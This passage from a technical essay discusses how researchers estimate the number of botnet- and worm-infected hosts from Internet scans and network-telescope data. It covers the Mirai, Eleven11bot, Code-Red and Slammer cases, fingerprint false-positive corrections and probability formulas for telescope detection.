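Some malware makes its host harder to scan. Mirai gets into a device by guessing the password of its remote-login service. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that Mirai then kills competing malware and any program using port 22 or 23, the usual remote-login ports. This keeps out rivals and also stops scanners from connecting to those services.

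A scan for open remote-login services therefore tends to find devices that Mirai could infect but hasn't. Mirai doesn't survive a restart, so a rebooted device can reappear in the scan until something infects it again. This makes trends hard to interpret. If the number of exposed devices falls by half in a week, owners may have secured them, or a worm may have infected them.

Antonakakis and colleagues identified devices infected with Mirai by a quirk in the packets they sent to a network telescope. They used scans only to find out what the infected devices were. Because an address can pass to a different machine, they accepted a reply to a Censys scan only if it came within 20 minutes of Mirai activity from the same address. This left 1.8 million replies from 1.2 million addresses, and 31.5% of the replies contained enough information to identify the type of device or its maker.

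Hajime blocks four ports as soon as it infects a device. Herwig and colleagues measured how many of its hosts an ordinary scan could still reach. In one week of April 2018, they recorded 2.2 million pairs of an address and a day on which a Hajime bot was active there. Censys had successfully scanned the address on the same day in 468,073 of those cases, or 21%, so even a perfect fingerprint applied to the Censys data would have missed about four fifths of them. Blocked ports probably don't account for the whole gap, since some of the devices may never have offered a service that Censys looked for.

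### The Eleven11bot count

Fingerprints can fail, as in the Eleven11bot count mentioned earlier, where estimates made within a week of each other differed by a factor of 17.

In late February, the network-security group Nokia Deepfield noticed exceptionally large flooding attacks from addresses most of which had no record of such attacks. According to SecurityWeek's *New Eleven11bot DDoS Botnet Powered by 80,000 Hacked Devices*, Nokia reported on 28 February that the botnet behind them had about 30,000 devices, mainly security cameras and video recorders. Shadowserver then began scanning for it, counting a device as infected if its reply on TCP port 17000 had the form "head[...]1111". On 4 March it reported about 86,400 infected devices, including 25,000 in the United States and 10,000 in Britain.

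Censys searched for devices whose configuration and banners matched those Nokia had described, and found only 1,400 addresses. It gave the list to GreyNoise, whose sensors had received traffic from 1,042 of them in the previous 30 days. Cameras and recorders don't normally open connections to unfamiliar machines, so GreyNoise took this as a sign that the devices were compromised. But it had classified only 305 of the addresses as malicious, and 61% of the 1,042 were in Iran, which hardly appeared in the other accounts.

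On 5 March GreyNoise traced the "head[...]1111" reply to HiSilicon's ordinary management protocol and lowered the estimate to fewer than 5,000, which again was not a count of infected machines. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the new estimate relied partly on a 2024 security advisory about the recorders' software and on figures for deployed hardware, and that GreyNoise acknowledged the total could be higher.

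Nokia stood by its figure of 30,000. Its researcher Jérôme Meyer said the figure was "directly derived from attack data", with details of each device added from Nokia's own scans. According to TechSpot, he told reporters that Shadowserver had probably mistaken distinctive device information for a sign of infection, and that the attacks kept coming from the same 20,000 to 30,000 addresses. If Nokia had been counting the same devices again under new addresses, the set of addresses would have kept changing between attacks.

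Later evidence also points to a number in the tens of thousands. NETSCOUT's *161 Days of Eleven11* traced the botnet's command servers to RapperBot, which researchers had been following since 2021, and estimated that it had infected a number of hosts "in the mid five-digit range" at its peak. NETSCOUT added that changing addresses made an exact count difficult.

In June 2025 NICT, Japan's national communications research institute, found that RapperBot was looking up an unregistered domain name. It registered the name, set up a sinkhole and logged about 60,000 hosts. About 50,000 remained after it removed duplicate hardware addresses and devices whose maker it couldn't identify, and 65% of those came from the Chinese manufacturer TVT. *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, an August 2025 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of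 Alaska, alleges that RapperBot, which it also calls the "Eleven Eleven Botnet", used roughly 65,000 to 95,000 devices. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* puts the botnet at more than 30,000 devices when first observed.

GreyNoise's estimate was therefore almost certainly too low, and Nokia's was probably about right for the hosts attacking at the time. The botnet may well have grown between March and June. Shadowserver's figure of 86,400 falls within the prosecutors' range, but that doesn't show that its test was accurate.

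The mistake was easy to make. Finding that most of the devices behind an attack send the same odd reply shows that infected devices tend to send it. But counting infections by scanning requires knowing what share of the devices that send the reply are infected. Even if all of Nokia's 30,000 had been among Shadowserver's 86,400, that share would have been only 35%. If GreyNoise had been right, it would have been below 6%.

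Researchers therefore have to test a fingerprint on healthy machines as well as infected ones. In this case, buying one of the recorders and looking at its replies would have been enough, or searching archived scans from before the botnet existed. Antonakakis and colleagues did the equivalent check for the quirk in Mirai's packets and found only three addresses that had sent such packets before Mirai appeared.

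### Correcting the count for false detections

If researchers know how often a fingerprint is wrong, they can correct the count. A scan's detections consist of the infected hosts it recognises plus the healthy ones it mislabels:

observed prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × false-positive rate

Here, prevalence is the infected share of the addresses tested. Solving for the true prevalence gives a formula that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

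true prevalence = (observed prevalence − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a botnet has 5,000 hosts with public addresses, and a fingerprint has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That sounds like an excellent test. But a scan of 3.7 billion addresses will produce

3,700,000,000 × 0.00001 = 37,000 false detections

along with 4,000 correct ones. More than 90% of the 41,000 detections are wrong. Even with perfect sensitivity, the false detections would outnumber the 5,000 real bots by more than seven to one.

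The formula recovers the right total from these numbers. The observed prevalence is 41,000 ÷ 3.7 billion, or about 1.108 in 100,000. Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by just under 0.8 gives 0.135 in 100,000, which is 5,000 hosts. The result is correct only because the example's false-positive rate is known exactly. The table shows what happens if the researchers assume a rate of 1 in 100,000 and are off by a tenth.

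| Actual false positives per 100,000 | False detections | All detections | Corrected estimate of infected hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33,300 | 37,300 | about 375 |
| 1.0 | 37,000 | 41,000 | about 5,000 |
| 1.1 | 40,700 | 44,700 | about 9,600 |

Measuring the false detection rate to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 100 false detections. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, researchers would need to test some 10 million machines known to be healthy. They would need to test about 300,000, with no false detections, just to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. BotScan's 800 harmless servers are enough to show that the method works, but not to support a count across the whole Internet.

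The Eleven11bot signature was rare among healthy hosts. If 30,000 of the 86,400 devices Shadowserver listed had been infected, the 56,400 healthy ones would have been 1.5 in every 100,000 addresses scanned. A fingerprint can therefore classify 99.998% of healthy addresses correctly and still produce a list made up mostly of healthy devices.

The false-positive rate also depends on which machines the scan covers. BotScan wrongly flagged five of 800 test servers, or about 0.6%. At that rate, the roughly 27,700 addresses that responded in its first case study would have produced about 170 false detections among the 382 servers it flagged. The real number must have been much lower, because at least one threat feed had already reported 318 of those servers and the team inspected the other 64 by hand. The test servers included honeypots and services that tend to echo whatever they receive, which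 probably made the test harder than the real scan. A different test set could easily be less demanding than the real scan and understate its false-positive rate.

Leaving silent addresses out of the calculation raises the false-positive rate but doesn't change the number of false detections. If all 37,000 come from 37 million machines that answer, the rate among those machines is 1 in 1,000. Repeating the scan removes few of them, because a healthy camera will send the same misleading reply tomorrow.

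A second test does help if its errors have different causes from the first's. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the healthy machines that the first test flagged, the 37,000 false detections fall to 37. GreyNoise's check of the Censys list was a test of this kind, since it compared the devices' responses to probes with the traffic they sent unprompted. But it couldn't determine whether the 358 addresses that never contacted a GreyNoise sensor were healthy or were infected and sending their traffic elsewhere.

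## Running a network telescope

An infected host that no scan can reach may still send probes to find new victims. If it picks its targets at random, some probes go to unused addresses, where a telescope can record them. In *Through a Smaller Lens*, Degen, Kempen and colleagues (2026) compared three research telescopes as they stood in April 2025. The largest, which CAIDA runs at the University of California San Diego (UCSD), monitored 10.9 million addresses. Merit, a network operator in Michigan, monitored 476,000, and SURF, the Dutch national research network, monitored 66,300. During one hour on 5 April, about 3.5 billion packets reached UCSD, 209 million reached Merit and 25 million reached SURF. Each unused address therefore received roughly one packet every 8 to 11 seconds.

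### Sorting the traffic

The packets that reach a network telescope come from scanners, worms, victims of flooding attacks and misconfigured machines. Operators have to tell these sources apart without replying to any of them.

Backscatter is the easiest traffic to remove because it consists of SYN-ACKs, resets and error messages, all replies to packets the telescope never sent. Most of the other TCP packets are bare SYNs. *How to Operate a Meta-Telescope in your Spare Time* (Wagner, Ranadive and colleagues, 2023) found that at least 93% of the TCP packets at the telescopes it examined were 40 bytes long, the typical size of a SYN with no options or data.

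Misconfigured machines tend to send many packets to very few addresses, for instance because someone mistyped a server's address. Scanners and worms tend to send a few packets to each of many addresses, so the usual test counts how many different addresses a source contacts. Zeek, a free network-monitoring program, by default reports a source as a scanner once it has tried 25 addresses on one port within five minutes. Counting ports instead can miss a worm that attacks a single port. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (Ismail, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) used a test of this kind, flagging sources at Merit that had tried at least five ports.

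Separating worms from other scanners is harder, because a worm's first packet is also a SYN. Operators can at least remove the scanners that identify themselves. In *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026) looked up the registered names of source addresses and traced 5.9 million connection attempts to well-known scanners such as Shodan, Censys and Shadowserver. Merit's records also have fields that mark traffic from ZMap, from a similar tool called Masscan, and from Mirai, whose packets have the quirk described earlier. Until someone finds a similar quirk in a new worm's packets, the hosts it infects look like any other unexplained scanners.

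Packet totals are a poor measure of the number of infected machines. In the 2026 Merit study of 22 million packets from ten days of January 2025, 392 source addresses sent 81% of the packets.

### Forged senders

Backscatter comes from real machines, but other packets are sent directly to the telescope with forged source addresses. These can ruin a count of hosts, because one machine that forges a new address for every packet can look like millions. An ordinary server can detect the forgery because nobody completes the handshake, but a telescope never replies, so its operators have to look for patterns instead.

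One pattern is a burst of packets from address blocks that have no route on the Internet and so can't contain a working sender. *Lost in Space* (2014) describes filters for UCSD based on such patterns. They cut the share of apparent source blocks that were unrouted from 31.6% to around 0.05%. Degen and colleagues tried an older set of filters on the 2025 data but decided not to use them, because the filters threw out packets to UDP port 80, which a newer web protocol uses, and left obvious bursts in place.

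The team instead counted the distinct source addresses in every five-minute interval and looked for intervals with more than twice the average. UCSD had two large bursts, which peaked at 79 and 18 times the average. For each burst, the team noted the times, target addresses, ports and protocols, and removed the packets that matched. Merit and SURF had no intervals above the threshold. The method catches only bursts, so forged source addresses that arrive at a slow, steady rate stay in the data and inflate the count.

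Requiring two packets from each source address would remove most randomly forged addresses. If a million packets with randomly forged source addresses reach a telescope, fewer than 120 of those addresses are likely to appear twice. But the rule also removes real hosts that have sent only one packet to the telescope so far, and there may be many of those if the telescope is small.

### How long a host takes to appear

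Let p be the telescope's coverage fraction, which is the number of addresses it monitors divided by 2^32. A randomly aimed probe reaches the telescope with probability p and misses it with probability 1 − p. A host that sends r probes a second for T seconds makes rT attempts. If the attempts are independent, they all miss with probability (1 − p)^(rT), so

P(at least one packet arrives) = 1 − (1 − p)^(rT)

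The first hit takes 1/p probes on average, which gives

mean wait = 1/(rp)

About 37% of hosts take longer than the mean, so it is often more useful to know when 95% of them will have appeared. Setting the probability to 0.95 and solving for T gives

95% wait = ln(0.05) / (r × ln(1 − p)) ≈ 3/(rp)

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% wait is about three times the mean.

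At UCSD, p is 10,900,000 ÷ 4,294,967,296, or one in 394. A host that sends ten probes a second, about as fast as Code-Red, takes an average of 394 probes, or 39 seconds, to reach the telescope. The table gives the same calculation for the other two telescopes and for a block of 256 addresses.

| Telescope | Addresses | Mean wait | 95% wait | Chance of a packet within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
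| UCSD | 10.9 million | 39 seconds | 2 minutes | over 99.99% |
| Merit | 476,000 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 98% |
| SURF | 66,300 | 1.8 hours | 5.4 hours | 43% |
| One /24 block | 256 | 19 days | 58 days | 0.2% |

A host that sends one probe a second takes ten times as long to appear as one that sends ten. Many hosts don't keep probing that long. If an infected camera sends ten probes a second and someone switches it off after half an hour, it has an 86% chance of reaching Merit's telescope and a 24% chance of reaching SURF's.

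Moore and three colleagues set out this reasoning in a 2004 technical report. They pointed out that chance also produces long gaps between packets reaching the telescope from a host that never stops probing. If operators treat five minutes of silence as the end of an infection, they could record one Code-Red host as several infections over a week, even with a telescope covering a whole /8.

### Asking for more than one packet

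The simplest rule is to count every source that sends one packet. Safaei Pour and Bou-Harb, in *Implications of Theoretic Derivations on Empirical Passive Measurements*, treat this only as a theoretical benchmark, since backscatter and misconfiguration would set it off too often. In practice, operators usually wait for some minimum number of packets, k. If a host sends N randomly aimed packets, then

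P(at least k arrive) = 1 − Σ C(N, y) × p^y × (1 − p)^(N − y), summed over y from 0 to k − 1

where C(N, y) is the number of ways to choose y packets out of N. Moore's report gives the example of a flooding victim that sends 500 replies a second for one minute, or 30,000 in all. A /8 telescope has a 95.2% chance of receiving at least 100 of them. A /16 has only a 36.7% chance of receiving even one.

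Waiting for k packets from an infected host takes, on average, k times as long as waiting for one. If the host scans at Code-Red's speed, five packets take a little over three minutes on average to arrive at UCSD and nine hours at SURF.

Researchers classify a source as a scanner if it contacts enough addresses within a set time. Zeek's threshold of 25 addresses doesn't suit telescopes of every size, so Kempen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on UCSD, on SURF and on their own small telescope, which had 336 addresses in commercial clouds. For each telescope, they chose the point where the number of flagged sources stopped falling steeply as the threshold rose, and checked that the remaining sources still included many from public lists of known attackers and research scanners. The resulting thresholds for a 15-minute window were 25 addresses at UCSD, 15 at SURF and 10 in the clouds.

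Raising the threshold at UCSD from 2 to 25 cut the number of sources in the main category of scanner from 1.2 million to 47,000, although some of the missing sources moved to another category. A randomly probing host has to send about 11 probes a second to average 25 hits at UCSD in 15 minutes. Over the same period, it needs about 1,100 probes a second to average 15 hits at SURF and about 142,000 to average 10 in the clouds. A host at Code-Red's speed would average only 0.14 hits at SURF. These thresholds are suitable for studying fast scanners, but a count of infected hosts based on them would miss most slow ones.

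A fingerprint avoids much of this problem. Almost nothing except Mirai sends packets with Mirai's fingerprint, so one packet is good evidence of an infected host. Without a fingerprint, the analyst can lower k and lengthen the window, but the count will then include more stray traffic and be more distorted by address churn.

A botnet can also make each host harder to notice by dividing a scan among many hosts. Kempen and colleagues cite a botnet that scanned the whole IPv4 space from about 3 million addresses. If that many hosts split one scan evenly, each would send around 1,400 probes. UCSD at its 2025 size would receive three or four packets from each host, and SURF would receive one packet from about one in 45 hosts.

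### When the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that hosts choose targets independently and uniformly at random from all IPv4 addresses. Malware often departs from this. It may skip some ranges, prefer addresses near its own, or have a faulty random number generator. Skipping unusable ranges has little effect. If a worm picks only from the roughly 3.7 billion public addresses, each probe is about 16% more likely to reach a telescope, so the waits are slightly shorter. But if a worm skips the telescope's range, none of the hosts it infects will ever appear in the telescope's data.

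Moore and colleagues warn that these biases are hard to detect without the malware's code. A telescope cannot distinguish a host that sends five probes a second to the half of the address space containing the telescope from one that sends ten a second to the whole space. Independence between probes matters less, at least over short periods. A scanner that visits addresses in ZMap's random order reaches a telescope about as soon as the formula predicts, but one that works in numerical order may not reach a single large block for hours and then probe every address in it.

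The coverage fraction can also change without anyone outside noticing. UCSD's operators keep a list of addresses in their range that are in use and exclude them from the data. *Understanding and Monitoring the Data Collected by the UCSD-NT* (Männel, Mücke and colleagues, 2025) shows an apparent fall in traffic that came entirely from additions to this list. It also shows that sources outside the United States seemed to become less active during large scans from American addresses, because the scans overloaded the equipment and it dropped packets from all sources. The operators now measure the real coverage directly by sending their own scans to the telescope and checking how many packets arrive. Anyone estimating a population would benefit from asking for the results.

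Some older records are missing altogether. Merit's telescope saves one file an hour, and *Merit Network Telescope* (Ismail, Hammad and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28,549 files are missing between October 2005 and June 2025, or about one hour in six. More than half of them date from 2011 to 2014, so an apparent fall in the number of infected hosts during those years could be due to missing files.

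### The 2026 replication

Unused addresses have become expensive. The 2026 Merit study cites a value of nearly $396,000 for a block of 8,192 addresses, and at that price UCSD's 10.9 million would be worth over $500 million. It also cites a survey that found 28 telescope projects, of which only 18 were believed to be still active. Degen and colleagues wanted to know how much researchers lose as telescopes shrink, so they repeated parts of a 2015 study, *Leveraging Internet Background Radiation for Opportunistic Network Analysis* by Benson, Dainotti and colleagues. Since that study, UCSD had lost 34% of its addresses and Merit 96%. (The 2025 history of Merit's telescope calls its 2018 reduction 60%, but going from a /8 to 1,856 blocks of 256 addresses is a cut of 97%.)

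The team used data from 5 to 11 April 2025 and added SURF, a smaller telescope in another part of the world. UCSD's compressed packets for the period took up 20.4 terabytes, so the team used one randomly chosen hour from each day for most comparisons.

As a telescope grows, each added address finds fewer new sources. In an hour at Merit and SURF, a block of 256 addresses received packets from about 7,300 different source addresses, and a block of 65,536 received packets from about 79,000. Monitoring 256 times as many addresses therefore found only about 11 times as many sources, an average increase of roughly a third per doubling. The detection formula would predict much the same for a mixture of fast and slow sources, because a small block already catches the fast ones and the extra addresses help only with the slow ones.

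A longer observation can partly make up for a smaller telescope. The researchers counted the autonomous systems (networks under a single management, such as an Internet provider) among the sources. To observe at least 10% of those on the Internet, UCSD needed five minutes, Merit two hours and SURF 12 hours. UCSD is 23 times the size of Merit, so if the time needed rose in proportion, Merit would need just under two hours. Merit is about seven times the size of SURF, so SURF would need about 14 hours. The match with the measured times is rough, since the team tried only a few window lengths, but it suggests that size and time are nearly interchangeable for observing autonomous systems. They are less interchangeable for counting machines, because a longer window brings more address churn.

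### The sources that seem to miss UCSD

To compare the telescopes fairly, Degen and colleagues took one block of 65,536 addresses from each and listed the sources that reached it during the same hour. On average, 37.0% of the sources appeared in all three blocks. They calculated that a host probing random addresses must send at least 74 probes a second to have a 95% chance of reaching all three blocks within the hour. At ten probes a second, the chance is only about 8%. Many of the other 63% may therefore be hosts that probe at random but slowly, and their absence from one block doesn't show that they were avoiding it.

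However, the counts for one hour on 5 April suggest that some sources avoided the UCSD block. About 61,900 sources reached both the Merit and SURF blocks, and 62% of these also reached UCSD's. About 40,700 reached both Merit and UCSD, and 94% of these also reached SURF. If the sources had targeted addresses uniformly, the two percentages should have been about the same. Roughly a third of the sources active enough to reach both smaller telescopes appear to have left out the UCSD block. The researchers found the same imbalance when they compared every possible combination of blocks, and at every block size UCSD's addresses received traffic from at least 19.9% fewer sources than those of the other two.

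The study doesn't establish why. UCSD's range has been well known for years, and Wagner and colleagues note that scanners and attackers often put large telescopes on lists of addresses to skip. Some sources may also single out Merit and SURF. The effect on infection counts depends on whether the missing sources are infected hosts or commercial scanners. If they are mostly scanners, a count of a worm's hosts at UCSD could still be accurate. Otherwise, the count would be too low, and nobody could tell that from the detection formula.

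Location within a telescope made less difference. Most blocks of equal size received similar numbers of sources, but one UCSD block received 33 to 92% more than typical. The three UCSD blocks with the most sources had all contained networks in use during the previous year, so some machines may still have been trying to contact them.

### Spreading sensors around

For a worm that chooses its targets uniformly, only the total number of monitored addresses matters, not whether they are in one block or scattered. Scattered sensors help when targeting is uneven, because operators can compare them, and they are harder for attackers to avoid. But operators have to synchronise the clocks and allow for different losses at each site. CAIDA wrote in its 2025 annual report that it had received funding to build distributed telescopes and honeypots for IPv4 and IPv6.

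Some researchers use addresses that already serve another purpose. One content-delivery company recorded the unwanted packets that firewalls blocked at about 90,000 of its servers in more than 1,300 networks. *ChamaleoNet* (2025) describes a system that collects stray traffic to 34,304 addresses on a university campus, whether or not a machine is using them. These projects avoid the cost of idle addresses, but they require access to a working network's traffic, which the owners often can't share for privacy reasons.

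Anyone can rent sensors in a commercial cloud. For their 336-address telescope, Kempen and colleagues rented virtual machines from five providers in 143 regions, set them not to answer any IPv4 traffic, and ran them from 5 to 23 April 2025 at a cost of about $1,421. Each address received packets from 46 different sources an hour on average, compared with 1.1 at SURF and 0.09 at UCSD. Most of that gap is due to the telescopes' sizes, since the same fast scanners hit every address in a large block. The 256-address blocks at Merit and SURF, which are a fairer comparison, had about 28 sources per address. Cloud addresses therefore seem to receive traffic from more sources, though some of that traffic was meant for earlier tenants. Daily traffic fell from about 1,000 packets per address to under 800 over the period, as one would expect if this leftover traffic were declining.

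Cloud sensors are poorly suited to counting a botnet of household devices. A host sending ten random probes a second would take 15 days on average to reach even one of the 336 addresses, and matching SURF's coverage at the same price per address would cost about $15,600 a day. Among the thousand networks with the most scanners, hosting companies accounted for 82.6% of the scanners the cloud telescope detected, compared with 39.5% at UCSD. Scanners detected only by the cloud telescope mostly tried ports for encrypted web and mail services, while those detected only at UCSD or SURF most often tried port 23, the remote-login port that Mirai attacks.

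Kempen and colleagues found that only 0.60% of 941,000 scanners appeared at all three of UCSD, SURF and the cloud telescope. The overlap in the replication was 37%, but Degen's team used equal-sized blocks and counted every source that sent even one packet. Kempen's team compared telescopes of very different sizes and required at least ten contacts from each source. Few random probers could meet that threshold in the clouds, so the sizes and thresholds probably explain most of the missing overlap, rather than a choice by the scanners. The differences in ports are better evidence that some scanners do select cloud networks.

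### Meta-telescopes

Moore and colleagues suggested in 2004 that an operator could also monitor unused addresses from the middle of the Internet, by observing packets on their way to those addresses. Wagner and colleagues built such a system, which they call a meta-telescope, at 14 Internet exchange points, where networks connect to pass traffic to one another. They didn't own the addresses or know in advance which ones were unused, so they had to infer this from the traffic.

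Starting with about 6.2 million blocks of 256 addresses that received traffic on one day in April 2023, they kept only those that

- received TCP packets averaging no more than 44 bytes, which suggests connection attempts with no data;
- never appeared as the source of any traffic;
- were public and had a route on the Internet;
- received no more than 1.7 million packets in the day, since a busier block might be sending its replies by another path.

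A block qualified only if every address in it with traffic passed these tests, and about 370,000 blocks qualified. The team then checked them against Censys scans, speed tests that users had run, and a survey of addresses that answer pings. At least 13.9% had active machines, and the team removed these. In an earlier trial at one provider, the packet-size test alone had mistaken fewer than 1% of active blocks for unused ones. But most routed blocks are in use, so even a small error rate puts many active blocks on the list, as it does when scanners use fingerprints.

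The tests also rejected blocks that were unused. With traffic from the exchange points, they identified 437 of the 1,856 blocks in a North American telescope as unused in one day, and 1,424 in a week. The limit of 1.7 million packets was too low for some telescopes, whose blocks received between 1.8 and 2.3 million a day on average. Forged packets caused further losses, because a single packet with a forged source address in an unused block makes the block look active. The longer the researchers watch, the more blocks they lose this way, unless they tolerate a few such packets.

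After the removals, the list still had about 319,000 blocks, or 82 million addresses, more than seven times as many as UCSD's telescope. They were spread over thousands of networks, which would make them hard for attackers to avoid. But the meta-telescope misses some packets sent to these addresses, because the exchange points keep only a sample of their traffic and never handle packets that take another route. A probe from a German provider may be much more likely to pass through one of the exchange points than a probe from Brazil. Since p is therefore unknown and differs between sources, researchers can't use the detection formula to estimate the total number of hosts from the number they observe. They would first have to measure the coverage, for example by sending known probes from many networks and counting how many the exchange points record.

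## Estimating the size and growth of an outbreak from telescope data

Researchers who know a telescope's coverage fraction, p, can scale up the number of packets it receives from a worm's hosts to estimate how much scanning the whole outbreak produces. They can also scale up the number of distinct source addresses to estimate how many hosts are taking part, provided the observation period is short enough for each address to represent one machine.

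### Scaling up packets and sources

If hosts choose their targets uniformly at random, the two estimates are

probes sent ≈ packets received / p

infected hosts ≈ sources seen / P(at least one packet arrives)

where the probability in the second line comes from the detection formula given earlier.

Suppose 10,000 infected hosts each send ten probes a second for one minute and then go offline. Each host's 600 probes give it a 78% chance of appearing at UCSD's telescope but a 6.4% chance at Merit's. Merit would record about 643 sources, and dividing 643 by 0.0643 recovers the 10,000. Random variation alone would typically move this estimate by about 4% either way.

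A wrong assumption about the hosts can cause a far larger error. If the hosts had really stayed online for two minutes, 643 sources at Merit would mean only about 5,200 hosts. The same mistake would matter much less at UCSD, because most hosts appear there in either case. The true number would be about 8,200 instead of 10,000.

Packet totals depend only on the number of hosts multiplied by their scanning speed, so they can't determine either one separately. The 10,000 hosts send 6 million probes between them, of which about 665 reach Merit. A thousand hosts sending 100 probes a second for a minute would produce the same total. Moore's 2004 report shows that this ambiguity persists throughout an outbreak. Counting source addresses as well resolves it. The 665 packets would come from about 643 addresses in the first case and about 486 in the second, because faster hosts are more likely to reach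 the telescope more than once.

Hosts also probe at different speeds, and assuming they all probe at the average speed makes the estimate too low. Suppose half of the 10,000 hosts send one probe a second and the other half send 19, so the average is still ten. UCSD would record about 5,400 hosts in the minute, mostly fast ones. Dividing by 78% gives an estimate of 6,900 hosts, which is almost a third too low.

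### The growth curve

A worm that scans at random spreads slowly at first because few hosts are looking for victims, then quickly, and then slowly again because most probes reach machines that already have it or can't catch it. The standard model is the logistic curve, which epidemiologists also use:

I(t) = N / (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

Here I(t) is the number of infected hosts at time t, N is the number of vulnerable hosts, and T is the time when half of them are infected. K is the initial growth rate. If each infected host sends r probes per second, K = rN / 2^32, because a random probe reaches a vulnerable host with probability N / 2^32. The early doubling time is ln(2) / K. Growth peaks at time T, at NK/4 hosts per unit of time.

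Infected hosts take time to appear at a telescope, so the recorded infection curve lags behind the real one. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm with 360,000 vulnerable hosts, each sending ten probes a second once infected. The curve recorded at a /8 telescope was almost identical to the true one, but at a /16 it was late and had the wrong shape.

Their report describes a correction, devised by Cliff Zou and others, for a worm whose hosts stay infected and scan at a constant speed. Let q be the chance that an infected host appears within one time step. Then

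infected hosts ≈ sources seen so far + (new sources in the next step) / q

If each infected host sends ten probes a second, a /16 telescope has a probability q of about 0.42 of seeing a given host within an hour. Suppose the cumulative count rises from 20,000 to 50,000 in that hour. Dividing the 30,000 new sources by q gives about 71,000 hosts that were infected but unseen when the hour began. Adding the 20,000 already seen gives an estimate of 91,000 infected hosts. The correction fails once owners start cleaning their machines, because it continues to count hosts that have stopped scanning.

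Another approach is to fit the model directly to the data. In the simulations, fitting it to the number of scans worked even for a /24 telescope, because the hosts' combined traffic closely follows the true curve. Fitting it to the number of hosts worked only for telescopes of /17 or larger. First attempts with hosts from real outbreaks gave much worse fits than those to simulated data.

### Code-Red

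The Code-Red outbreak was an early real-world test of the logistic model. Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002), in *Code-Red*, combined data from a /8 telescope and two /16 networks and counted more than 359,000 infected addresses on 19 July 2001 (UTC).

The researchers counted a source only after it had sent SYN packets on port 80 to at least two unused addresses. This removed most packets with randomly forged senders and delayed the count of infected hosts only slightly. A host sending 11 probes a second, the rate they observed, needs about 47 seconds on average to reach a /8 telescope twice. Ordinary port scanners could still meet this criterion, but before the outbreak only 100 to 600 hosts had been scanning the telescope in any two-hour period.

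The researchers compared the counts with a logistic curve in which N is 360,000 and K is 1.6 an hour. The curve's fastest growth is

360,000 × 1.6 / 4 = 144,000 hosts an hour = 2,400 a minute

The recorded rate peaked at about 2,000 hosts a minute, which is good agreement given the problems with the data. At 16:30, close to the peak, a filter on a campus router cut off the main telescope feed, so the researchers had to rely on sampled records. A gap in those records later made 7,700 hosts seem to appear in a single minute.

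The model's other implications fit less well. A K of 1.6 means that the worm doubled every 26 minutes at first, whereas later papers give 37 minutes for Code-Red. The slower doubling would limit the peak to about 1,700 new hosts a minute, fewer than the telescope recorded. A K of 1.6 also implies that each host tried about five new addresses a second, roughly half the observed rate of 11 packets a second. Part of the difference may arise because Windows resends a SYN that gets no reply, so a telescope can receive two or more packets for a single choice of target.

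Because Code-Red stopped spreading at midnight, the count of 359,000 may not include every vulnerable machine. When the worm started again on 1 August, it reached about 275,000 addresses in a day. Moore and colleagues attribute most of the drop to owners installing Microsoft's patch.

In an earlier version of Code-Red, released on 12 July, every infected host probed the same addresses in the same order because the worm's author had given its random number generator a fixed starting value. The /8 telescope contained 23 of the addresses early in that sequence, and each newly infected host probed all 23 within 15 minutes. This made the hosts easy to recognise, but because their targets were not random, multiplying their packets by 256 would not have shown how much of the Internet they were scanning.

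### Worms that prefer nearby addresses

CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw in Microsoft's server, appeared on 4 August 2001. It sent half of its probes to addresses in the infected host's /8, three eighths to addresses in the host's /16, and one eighth to completely random addresses. Neighbouring machines often run the same software, so favouring nearby addresses can find victims faster than random scanning.

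It also makes p depend on where each host is. A /8 telescope that contains no infected hosts receives only its share of the fully random probes:

1/8 × 1/256 = 1/2,048

An analyst who assumed uniform scanning and multiplied a /8 telescope's packet count by 256 would estimate an eighth of the true number of probes. The host's location matters even more for a smaller telescope. A /16 telescope receives one in 524,288 of the probes from a host in a distant /8, but about one in 512 from a host in its own /8. Two hosts that scan identically would therefore differ about a thousandfold in the number of packets they send to the telescope.

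If researchers have the worm's code, they can calculate a separate p for each group of sources and scale each group by its own value. But they can't use a single logistic curve, because it assumes that every infected host is equally likely to reach every vulnerable one. A worm with local preference may infect every vulnerable host in one network within minutes of the first infection there, while a similar network elsewhere has no infections.

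Moore and colleagues couldn't measure CodeRedII separately from Code-Red. Both worms opened connections to the same port, so telling them apart would have required the data they sent after the handshake, which a telescope never receives. CodeRedII ran at least three times as many scanning threads as Code-Red, but it sent so few probes beyond addresses near the infected host that the telescope's total traffic hardly changed.

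### Slammer fills the telescope's link

Code-Red had to wait for each connection to open or fail before it could try another address. Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked Microsoft's database software, didn't have to wait because the whole worm fitted into one 404-byte UDP packet. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that a host sent about 4,000 probes a second on average in the early phase, and that the fastest sent 26,000. The same team's preliminary report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute.

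After about three minutes, the hosts were together sending more than 55 million probes a second, and growth slowed because their networks couldn't carry more. Hosts that shared a crowded connection had each slowed down, so dividing the total by the early average of 4,000 probes a second per host would undercount them. That calculation gives only about 14,000 hosts, but the team's monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour.

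The telescope's own connection can also become full. The most accurate early data came from a /8 telescope at the University of Wisconsin, where the packet count, multiplied by 256, peaked at 80 million probes a second. Wei and Mirkovic (2008), in *Correcting Congestion-Based Error in Network Telescope's Observations of Worm Dynamics*, worked back from that figure to the traffic that had actually arrived:

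80,000,000 / 256 × 404 bytes × 8 bits ≈ 1 gigabit a second

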